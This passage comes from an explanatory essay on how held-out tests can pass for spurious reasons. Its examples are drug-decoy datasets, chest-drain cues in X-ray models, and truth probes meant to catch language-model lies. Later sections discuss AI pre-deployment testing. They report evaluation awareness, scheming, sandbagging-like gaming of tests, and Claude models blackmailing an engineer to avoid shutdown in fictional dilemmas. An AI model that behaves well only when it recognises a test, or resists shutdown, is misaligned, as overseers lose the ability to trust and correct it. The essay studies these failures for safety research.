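| Different, with a similar function | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Different, with a different function | 0.62 | 0.50 |

With the new decoys, a model can exploit only the resemblance among actives. This shortcut is group-specific. It helps a great deal on the same protein but not at all on proteins with a different function, so holding out unrelated proteins exposes it. The original decoys add a shared cue that raises the average for unrelated proteins from 0.50 to 0.62.

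For some proteins, the shared cue was far stronger than this average suggests. Eleven networks trained on proteins unrelated to the enzyme COMT scored above 0.9 on it, and the one trained on HIV integrase reached 0.998. Many research groups had tried to make their tests stricter by excluding test proteins with sequences similar to those in the training set. This wouldn't have helped here, since none of the eleven training proteins was similar to COMT in sequence.

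Chen and colleagues advised developers of machine-learning methods to avoid DUD-E if possible. *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning*, a 2022 review, also warns against training on it but notes that it can still serve as an independent test set. A model trained on other data has not learned what DUD-E's decoys look like.

*Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* describes DeepCoy, a program that generates decoys whose physical properties match those of the actives more closely than earlier decoys do. This should remove simple cues such as weight, but other cues may remain because the new decoys differ from the actives in structure about as much as the old ones did.

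### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Any X-ray taken while the drain is in place shows the drain as well as the disease, so a model could learn to detect the drain.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports signs of this in a model trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a chest drain. He then found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The cases without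 a drain matter most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal while a treated one is usually harmless.

Neither this study nor the other studies of the drain cue described here ran a leave-hospital-out test. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, came closest, with a test at a university hospital in Munich. One of their algorithms, trained only on ChestX-ray14, had an overall AUC of 0.726 in Munich, with 0.767 on pneumothoraces with a tube and 0.601 on those without. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* describes the same pattern for CheXNet, which was also trained on ChestX-ray14.

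The cue worked in Munich because doctors there also treat pneumothorax with tubes. A tube was visible in 75% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax on one side and in 13% of those without a pneumothorax. A rule based only on whether a tube was visible would therefore be right on 75% of the first group and 87% of the second, which gives an AUC of 0.81. In this test at a new hospital, a rule with no ability to recognise the disease would have scored higher than both the algorithm, at 0.726, and the 0.778 that Rueckel and colleagues give as the limit for established algorithms trained on public data.

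The algorithms didn't exactly pass in Munich. CheXNet had scored up to 0.889 on its own dataset, so the lower Munich results were a sign that something was wrong. But the Munich patients were all lying down, which makes X-rays harder to interpret and could also have lowered the scores. The overall score didn't show that tubes were involved, and the researchers could see the pattern only because they had recorded which patients had them.

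Poor results without a drain don't prove that a model relies on drains, since untreated pneumothoraces might be smaller and harder to see. Size is a less likely explanation in the Munich data, where about 40% of the pneumothoraces were less than 1 cm wide, both with and without tubes. Performance also got worse as more of the X-rays without a pneumothorax contained tubes, as expected if the algorithm used tubes as a sign of disease.

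*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found further signs of the shortcut in ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, another large collection. In CheXpert, models detected pneumothorax better in one sex than in the other. Once the researchers balanced the data for drains, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Rueckel and colleagues reduced the bias with a second algorithm, trained on images where people had outlined the pneumothorax. It scored 0.892 with tubes and 0.831 without, so the gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. The outlines may not explain all of the improvement, because this algorithm's training data also came from more hospitals, and about 3% came from the Munich hospital itself.

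ChestX-ray14 remains in use, though with more caution. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) mentions that ChestX-ray14 has positive labels on images taken after treatment, and repeats its main result on SIIM-ACR, where a radiologist marked each pneumothorax. These labels are more reliable, but the images may still show drains, because the SIIM images that Rueckel and colleagues used all came from ChestX-ray14.

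### Why the groups missed the cues

The groups in these cases followed the subject matter, such as the genre of a text or the protein a drug should bind to, while the cues came from how people had produced the data. Each step had a good reason. Asking every worker for three kinds of sentence kept the labels balanced, and discarding similar molecules kept accidental binders out of the decoys. The dataset's makers didn't choose the drains, which doctors had inserted to treat their patients. Those reasons applied equally to a new genre, protein or hospital, so the cue appeared there too. The DUD-E experiment is the cleanest demonstration, because the researchers tested the same networks on the same 92 proteins and changed only the decoys.

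## Do lie detectors for language models pass held-out topics for the wrong reason?

At least one early lie detector passed for the wrong reason. In 2023, researchers trained it on true and false sentences about several topics, and it also worked on a topic they had left out. But the sentences in every topic were affirmative, and the detector failed on sentences containing "not". Newer detectors work on negated sentences, but many still depend on other features that accompanied honesty throughout their training data, such as following instructions.

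### How a truth probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. To build a truth probe, researchers give the model statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India". They record one layer's activations at the end of each statement, mark them as true or false, and fit a small classifier. A common choice, logistic regression, computes

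$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

where $a$ is the list of activations, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and true statements lie further along it than false ones.

Researchers generally say that a model lies if it states something it "believes" to be false, so a false statement isn't always a lie. They take the model's beliefs to be the answers it gives when it has no reason to lie. A truth probe can serve as a lie detector if it is applied to the activations from the model's own replies.

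Researchers hold out topics because nobody knows in advance which topics a model will lie about. The test can also expose shortcuts that work only on particular topics, and such shortcuts exist. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) removed the two directions most closely tied to truth from a model's activations. A classifier trained on what remained could still separate true from false statements about cities, but what it learned didn't carry over to other topics.

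### Two successes in 2023

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on a language model's activations. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports that they used two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and that each time they trained the network on five topics and tested it on a sixth. Bürger and colleagues say the network's high accuracy suggested that language models represent internally whether a statement is true.

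Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built a detector that doesn't need activations. After a suspected lie, they ask the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, each in a fresh copy of the conversation, and a logistic regression classifies the answers. They trained it on replies from GPT-3.5, which they had instructed either to lie or to be honest. Some of the questions concern lying, some have no right answer, and ten are about plain facts, such as "Is Venezuela located in Asia?" The researchers also tried a detector with only the factual questions. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing:

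| What was new in the test | All 48 questions | Factual questions only |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset | above 0.99 | 0.98 |
| The category, such as mathematics | above 0.99 | 0.96 |
| The model lies about one topic only | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| The model plays a role with a reason to lie | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| The user suggests a wrong answer | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The right-hand column shows the effect of a shared spurious feature. When GPT-3.5 is instructed to lie, it often also lies in its answers to the follow-up questions, whatever the topic. Wrong answers to factual questions about Venezuela are therefore a good sign of a lie in every held-out dataset. A salesperson character who hides a product's faults has no reason to answer those questions incorrectly, and the factual questions were almost useless for detecting that character's lies.

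Pacchiardi and colleagues considered this problem and argue that it has little effect on the full detector. Questions without a right answer also worked, and it is unclear how a model would lie when answering them. The detector also recognised lies from GPT-3 models that had been fine-tuned to lie, with no instruction in the prompt (AUC 0.94 to 1.00). However, its output correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with how likely the model was to lie next. The detector could raise a false alarm about a model that had been told to lie but hadn't yet said anything false.

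### What happened when the sentences contained "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested Azaria and Mitchell's method on negated statements. Inserting "not" reverses a statement's truth. For example, "The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" is false, so "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'" is true. The tests used LLaMA 30b, according to *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a summary of the work. The probe did not generalize from affirmative to negated statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

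A detector would behave like this if it used a proxy rule, checking whether the two things in a sentence belong together, as Bhopal and India do. They belong together in true affirmative sentences and in false negated ones. Holding out cities, animals or inventors can't distinguish this rule from checking whether the sentence is true, because the sentences in all these topics were affirmative.

Bürger and colleagues described the problem geometrically. They approximate the activations for a statement from dataset $i$ as

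$$a \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the average for the dataset, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

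If all the training sentences are affirmative, $p$ is always 1 and the formula becomes $\mu_i + \tau(t_G + t_P)$. The two directions appear only as a sum, so no number of affirmative topics can separate them. Suppose a probe simply uses this sum as its direction. For negated sentences, where truth moves the activations along $t_G - t_P$, the gap it sees between true and false is proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

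If the two directions are equally long, the probe does no better than chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe tends to label true negated statements false and false ones true.

In LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions with one topic left out and tested them on that topic. Used alone, $t_P$ had an AUC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. A detector that used only $t_P$ would therefore have scored almost perfectly on a leave-topic-out test that contained only affirmative statements.

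Training on both affirmative and negated sentences largely solved the problem. Logistic regression then reached 94.6% accuracy across both kinds of sentence on held-out topics, and a new method that estimates $t_G$ separately reached 93.9%. The variety of sentences again mattered more than the number of topics. Bürger and colleagues cite earlier work by Marks and Tegmark, in which a probe trained on both kinds of sentence about a single topic generalized to other topics and to both kinds of sentence.

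The two methods were about equally good on held-out topics but not on lies that the model told in role-play. The role-play test used 26 scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites, each with a second version that gave the model no reason to lie. The new method classified 93.8% of the clear cases correctly. Logistic regression classified only 79% correctly, and its accuracy varied widely between training runs. A developer who compared the methods only on held-out topics would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The role-play test was small, though, with 49 lies and 55 honest replies that one researcher sorted by hand.

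### Is the probe at fault, or the language model?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation. They argue that the inconsistency lies in the language model itself, and that simple probes work across negation if the model represents truth consistently. For each of six topics, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions of the same statements. They did this for eight models of the Llama family:

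| Language model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct version | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onward, the kind of probe made hardly any difference. This supports the view that the language model matters, but the test counts any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a very low bar for a lie detector. In a separate check, Bao and colleagues trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, which can't represent truth, and one scored 0.58. In the formula above, a probe passes when $t_G$ is just slightly longer than $t_P$, even if it still misjudges many negations.

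The two explanations are compatible, because the language model determines how strong the polarity-sensitive direction is and the training sentences determine whether a probe can learn to ignore it. Either way, a developer could not have learned which models had the problem by holding out affirmative topics. Llama-2-7B, where the probes failed on all six topics, was one of the two models in Azaria and Mitchell's original test.

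### Falsehoods in character

Even a probe that handles negation may rely on something other than truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined this by having language models play 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in character. When asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, a model would say no as an assistant and yes as a conspiracy theorist.

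The researchers count the model's in-character answer as a lie because it contradicts what the same model says as an assistant. One could also call it acting, but they chose their definition for safety reasons, since the user reads the same falsehood either way.

In the data as collected, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) reveals whether a reply is true, because true replies always follow the assistant's prompt and false ones follow a persona's. Holding out one persona at a time would not remove this cue. The researchers therefore ran a second test with both the true and the false reply placed after the persona's prompt, so that only the reply differed.

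They also built three tests that set truth against a feature that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Models usually give a higher probability to true answers. Here the model plays a game that awards points for false ones, and after many rounds the false answer becomes the more likely one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 times 6 is 13, and leaves open whether she will say so. The true answer contradicts her belief.
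- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", which breaks the rule, and a wrong one as "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives the AUC on Llama 3.3 70B for eight earlier probes and a chat-adapted version of one of them. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank falsehoods as more truthful than true statements.

| What the probe learned from | Each reply after its own prompt | Both after the persona's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
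|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
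| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

Six of the nine rows have respectable scores in the first column, but two of those six fall below 0.5 when both replies follow the same prompt. This isn't simply because the model would not have written the true reply after that prompt, since the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99 when both replies followed the assistant's prompt instead.

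In the compliance column, the probes in the first two rows almost always ranked wrong answers in the right brackets above correct answers in the wrong brackets. These probes were trained on affirmative and negated sentences, and are of the type that had overcome the negation problem. The only probe that scored high in this column did badly on the personas.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe of their own. To the statements they added yes-or-no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and they labelled the correct answer as honest although it disobeyed. The new probe scored 0.98 on both persona tests and 1.00 on the other three. The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because the added examples set truth against those two features. The persona results are better evidence, since no personas appeared in training. A version with two topics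 instead of three did equally well, so the improvement came from the disobedient answers and not from the extra topic.

There are probably more such features. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored only 0.17 when both replies followed the persona's prompt, so some other feature must have caused its errors. The conversations also had only one question each, whereas models that adopt a character without being prompted often do so over a long exchange.

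### Holding out types of lie

A broader test treats types of lie as the groups. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, makes this possible. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), it contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four language models, divided into seven datasets.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes on one type of deception, instructed deception, in which the system prompt tells the model to deceive the user about a factual statement. The probes averaged an AUC of 0.99 on new statements. The researchers then tested them on three other types. In the first, the model denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose. In the second, that kind of pressure leads the model to choose a different answer from its usual one. In the third, the model claims the opposite of how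 it normally describes itself. The average AUC on these three types was 0.67, and for two models the probes did no better than guessing on the changed answers (0.49 and 0.47).

On Llama, the probes' performance dropped least on the false self-descriptions, where the prompt can also contain an instruction to lie. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect this instruction. If so, more examples of instructed lies would not help, and adding them did make results on new types slightly worse on average.

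Training on several types of lie does help. Al Zami and colleagues used six datasets to train and test probes for Llama-3.3-70B: five from Liars' Bench and one of true facts after opposing instructions. Probes trained on a single dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. Probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth.

A detector can also score well on a new type of lie by relying on a cue within that type. Of the 139 lies that Llama told about its knowledge under pressure, 125 were denials such as "I do not know the answer." Most honest replies contained no denial, so checking for a denial gives an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations.

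Al Zami and colleagues removed this cue by comparing 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence. Their directions for deceptive characters, built by comparing deceptive and honest role-play, now scored 0.71 to 0.72, no better than the best random directions. They built another direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. It scored 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on Mistral, above the random range, but only just exceeded that range on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there were few examples. Even on Llama and Mistral, the lies and honest replies answered different questions, so the direction may reflect the questions as well as the model's knowledge.

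A detector with a high AUC can still miss every lie. AUC measures how often lies score higher than honest replies, while a detector in use needs a fixed threshold. One probe had an AUC of 0.936 on the 139 lies about knowledge, but it caught none of them at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests.

### What each grouping left open

Each way of grouping the data tested one kind of variation and left other features the same throughout:

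| Grouping | What a good result supports | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The detector doesn't depend on one subject | Negated sentences, lies without an instruction to lie |
| Sentence form | It can handle "not" | Whether it follows truth or obedience to instructions |
| Persona, with the same prompt for both replies | It isn't just reading the system prompt | Characters that emerge during a long conversation |
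| Type of lie | It doesn't depend on one motive or setting | Deception without a false statement |

A model can mislead a user while saying nothing false. Berger (2026) tested three open-source models in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* and found that some could do this reliably. Holding out one type of lie at a time doesn't test whether a detector catches this kind of deception, because every group consists of lies.

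The available examples also may not represent the deception that most worries developers. Smith and Chughtai (2025) discuss models that researchers trained to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Such a model may be deceiving strategically, or it may only be showing a conditioned reflex. If it is a reflex, a detector could succeed on any number of these models without being tested on strategic deception.

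## What do all tests of an AI system before deployment have in common?

Developers test an AI system in situations where they can check its answers and have tried to remove any real chance of it doing serious harm. The situations exist only as tests, and they often share a format, such as a chat. Any of these properties could be a shared spurious feature, like the font on the forged invoices.

The evidence is most direct for the format. For the other features, it consists mainly of arguments, indirect signs and small models that researchers built to fail.

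### The case for testing on similar problems

Suppose a developer wants an AI system to do research in a field where nobody can yet tell which answers are right. The developer can look for similar fields that are about as difficult and have known answers. String theory might work, because experts who took no part in the training could check whether the system reproduces important results. With several such fields, the developer can hold out one at a time for testing.

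The developer can use the results in two ways. One is to compare training methods, pick the one that does best across the held-out fields, and apply it in the field of concern. The other is to train a single model on all the fields with known answers and rely on it to work in the field of concern. Comparing methods is less risky because it involves only a few choices, whereas training adjusts billions of numbers and so has far more opportunity to fit a flaw that all the fields share.

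Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used a similar design for an AI system that proposes ways to fix alignment failures. The system tries to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. A further benchmark, which the system never sees, tests whether the fix generalises. The benchmarks test each failure in different ways, so fitting one of them isn't enough. But each has a scorer, so even the held-out benchmark covers only behaviour that someone knew how to score.

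### An early testbed

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built a large collection of such comparisons, which they likened to the wind tunnels where engineers test aircraft parts before a flight. They studied reward models. A reward model judges which of two responses follows an instruction better, and developers use these judgements to train other models. The researchers trained reward models on one kind of instruction and tested them on another, for 69 such pairs.

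Some of the changes were large. A version of LLaMA-30B that had learned to judge answers to Python programming problems picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer might take this as a sign that the model had learned what it means to follow instructions.

Other pairs tested for particular mistakes, and the models did much worse on these. One instruction asked for the name of an animal that barks and told the responder not to use capitals, even though using them would earn $100. Models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the response in capitals. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for a wrong one.

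Clymer and colleagues compared the trained model with a rule that picks the more predictable response, as measured by an untrained language model. The trained model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples but was correct on only 66%. Predictable responses were usually the better ones in the training data too, so predictability looks like a shared spurious feature. However, the trained models' mistakes matched the rule's only slightly more often when the rule had worked well in training (correlation 0.2). The researchers therefore doubted that the models had learned to rely on predictability itself. The models may instead have learned related features common in internet text, such as a helpful manner.

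The team also compared training methods on the 15 hardest changes. On new examples like those in training, ordinary fine-tuning was right 94% of the time, and Mass Mean Shift, a method that reads the judgement from the model's activations, was right 86% of the time. On the changed instructions, Mass Mean Shift did better, improving on the predictability rule by 12% compared with 4% for fine-tuning. Matching the model's full ability would give about 48% on this scale. Even Mass Mean Shift was no better, or barely better, than guessing on 6 of the 15 changes.

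Clymer and colleagues chose these 15 partly because ordinary fine-tuning failed on them, so they aren't typical. The models are also far weaker than current ones. Among the models tested, larger ones handled the large changes of subject better, but on average they did no better on the changes that tested for particular mistakes.

### People can check the answers

In every field with known answers, people were able to work out those answers. A model could therefore learn either to give the true answer or to predict what people would conclude after all their checks. If people's conclusions are always right, the two rules score the same in every held-out field.

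If the conclusions contain predictable mistakes, the proxy rule scores higher. In this invented example, a panel of experts labels 1,000 questions in each of five fields and gets 20 wrong in each, always by preferring the more elegant of two explanations. In the field of concern, the panel would make this mistake on 300 of 1,000 questions.

| Rule the model learned | Score in every held-out field | Correct answers in those fields | Correct answers in the field of concern |
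|---|---|---|---|
| Give the true answer | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Give the panel's conclusion | 100% | 98% | 70% |

Like the leave-hospital-out test, which favoured the rule based on the drug dose, cross-validation here favours the rule that fails later.

Withholding some evidence from the training labels helps only partly. Suppose five instruments measure whether a system did what it should, and the developer trains on three and uses the other two as a check. A model that has learned to satisfy only the first three will fail the check. But a capable model may be able to predict which further checks people are likely to make. And if the developer later trains on the other two instruments as well, they are no longer an independent check.

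No experiment in the 2023 testbed could have distinguished between the two rules. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgement. They suggest using tasks at which models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text, where the right answer is on record even though people are poor at finding it.

People can also use other AI systems to help check answers that they couldn't check alone. Joe Carlsmith, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, considers how far this can go an open question. He worries that people may not notice when their ability to evaluate a system starts to decline. But he points out that flawed evaluation needn't lead to disaster. A system that was rewarded for cheating on some tasks will not necessarily try to seize power when it gets the chance.

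Another partial answer is to compare training methods instead of training one model on everything, because a method is less likely than a model to fit the habits of the people doing the checking. Either approach needs fields that resemble the one of concern, and these will become harder to find once AI systems are well ahead of the best human experts.

### The situation is a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, being recognisable as a test is a spurious feature that the tests share.

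Invented numbers show how this would affect the scores. Suppose a model never misbehaves in a situation it takes for a test, but misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes for real. It recognises 95% of tests. The rate of misbehaviour that the developers measure is then

$$(1 - 0.95) \times 20\% = 1\%$$

If the model recognises tests about fraud, medicine and computer security equally well, it misbehaves in 1% of the tests in each group, and holding out each group in turn reveals nothing. If the model also mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, it misbehaves in 19% of real use. If the developers then added a group of tests so realistic that the model recognised only half of them, it would misbehave in 10% of that group, and the difference from the other groups would warn the developers of the problem.

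Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) write in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that there is extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use. They cite a 2025 analysis by Greenblatt and Pan, which concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5's gaming of evaluations seriously undermined tests of its alignment, and that training on such tests seemed to have caused the gaming. They also cite 2026 work in which models reasoned about whether they were in training or under evaluation, and about which behaviour a likely grading system would score best.

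Research at Anthropic shows how training on test-like situations can improve test results without making a model much safer. The tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where, for example, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used Claude to generate similar dilemmas, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 records in which the assistant resisted temptation. The average rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15% across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. When the training replies also explained the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

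Training on dilemmas of this kind did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated assessment. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes little misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included these dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from the training dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models.

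These results don't prove that the model recognised the tests, since it may just have learned how to behave in one narrow kind of story. In either case, low rates on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests were weak evidence about other situations, because all three gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it.

An artificial situation can also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treated the dilemmas as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI systems do in science fiction. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Training on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail or anything like the test dilemmas.

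### An accidental proxy or a deliberate one

A model could behave better in tests without intending to, perhaps because its training rewarded careful behaviour in tidy, artificial-looking situations and never taught it to be careful in messier ones. A different model might understand that developers are testing it and behave well so that they will deploy it. Carlsmith calls this scheming if it is part of a plan to gain power. The two models could have identical scores on every held-out group.

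A greater variety of tests helps more against the accidental proxy than against a scheming model. A model that has only learned to be careful in tidy situations isn't hiding anything, so a messy enough test will expose it. A scheming model would look for signs of a test in each new group, and the group would expose it only if the model mistook the test for real use. Cross-validation on similar problems has the same weakness, because a scheming model could guess which problems have known answers and do honest work only on those.

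Carlsmith considers scheming the hardest part of making AI systems safe. He thinks behavioural tests alone may well be unable to rule it out in advanced systems that understand their situation. Most sciences don't face this difficulty, because the things they study aren't trying to mislead anyone.

Models can also misjudge whether a situation is real. If unusual situations tend to look like tests, a model may mistake an unusual real situation for a test and behave well there too. This might offer some protection when a decision is both rare and important, but developers would be relying on the model's mistake.

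### The model has no real chance to do serious harm

Carlsmith divides the situations that an AI system can face into safe and dangerous inputs. A dangerous input gives the system an option to go "rogue", such as by escaping human control, with some chance of success. Developers can't directly test whether the system would reject that option without exposing the world to the danger, so they have to train and test it on safe inputs. The system then has to behave safely on dangerous inputs on what Carlsmith calls the first safety-critical try, because a full loss of control would leave no opportunity to correct the mistake.

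The condition "no dangerous option is available" therefore holds in every group that developers can responsibly use. A system is "saferous" if it is safe only while some condition E holds, and this condition is a concrete example of E.

Getting something right the first time isn't always hard. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one. Engineers managed the first moon landing. An AI system also only has to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not every conceivable one.

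His most hopeful example is close to a leave-group-out test. Developers have never trained or tested an AI system with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. In every conversation, the system can press a button that gives it more computing power, which would help with almost any task, so it always has a reason to press it. The developers train it not to. They hold out fans of several other teams from this training, then find that the system doesn't press the button with them either. Unless the system is trying to mislead its developers, it very probably won't press the button with Dolphins fans.

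The example works because Dolphins fans resemble the fans in the held-out groups. Moving from safe to dangerous inputs may be a different kind of change from any that developers can study safely. Carlsmith mentions several ways that even a system that wasn't hiding anything beforehand could go wrong. Power might corrupt it, as it corrupts some people. New options might reveal that its good behaviour was brittle. It might reflect on its values in new ways and reach strange conclusions. Developers can study mild versions of these changes, but those may leave out what matters most. The earlier bound on failing groups would then not cover dangerous inputs.

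Carlsmith suggests making the change between testing and deployment as small as possible. He says developers should improve a system's abilities only while it faces safe inputs, then test it thoroughly before giving it dangerous options. In his analogy, giving a kind person a chance to rob you is less of a gamble than giving them that chance just after they take an intelligence-enhancing drug. If the first step goes well, that is some evidence about later steps, though each one is a new risk. Safe inputs also become scarcer as systems improve, because a system that is good enough at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to.

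A developer could try to make a system believe it has a dangerous option when it doesn't. Carlsmith thinks that this would help a great deal if it worked, but that a system smarter than its testers would probably recognise the deception. The test would then have the same problem as any other recognisable test.

Current models give some grounds for optimism. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that their good behaviour has carried over fairly well, though not perfectly, to situations unlike those in training. He complains that people who worry about alignment often count a model's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence but ignore its good behaviour. He also notes that image classifiers can be reliable enough for practical use even though they don't classify images quite as people do. This is a reasonable point about unfamiliar situations in general.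 But hardly any of the good behaviour so far occurred where a model could have permanently escaped human control, so it is weaker evidence about dangerous inputs. Carlsmith still thinks it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI systems with strange motives to turn down a chance of power.

### The format is the same

Nearly all of Anthropic's training for harmless behaviour in the Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this kind of training had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. It wasn't enough when a model acted as an agent, using tools such as email to carry out a task on its own, as in the blackmail test.

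The researchers considered three explanations for the blackmail. The safety training might have mistakenly encouraged it, training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap. They favour the third explanation because better safety data and the stories about well-behaved AI reduced the misbehaviour, and later reinforcement learning didn't bring it back, which it might have done if that training were the cause. This evidence is indirect, since a remedy can work without revealing the original cause.

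Changing the format gives more direct evidence. The researchers added descriptions of tools to the existing chat exercises and varied the system prompts. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools did not help answer them. Training on these exercises still substantially reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests. A developer who held out one chat topic at a time could not have found this gap, because every topic lacked tools.

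But training in the chat format can sometimes be enough. In another dataset, the user, not the model, faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice, which it gives without using tools. Training on 3 million tokens of these chats (a token is a word or part of a word) reduced misbehaviour in the agent tests as much as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the tests. The model trained on the advice chats also did better on the broader automated assessment.

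The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of producing the dataset, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. Without this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%. Some chat data therefore carried over to agents and some did not, and tests within the chat format could not have distinguished between them. Anthropic was studying its own models, and the agent tests are fictional, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the models would misbehave in real work.

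### A model that gets worse where nobody trains it

Barzdukas and colleagues built small language models whose behaviour depends on a label at the start of each question. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 1B. The questions came from a multiple-choice science test, and each appeared once with the label "Distribution: A" and once with the label "Distribution: B". The researchers invented two characters:

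| Character | Questions labelled A | Questions labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Answers correctly | Refuses |
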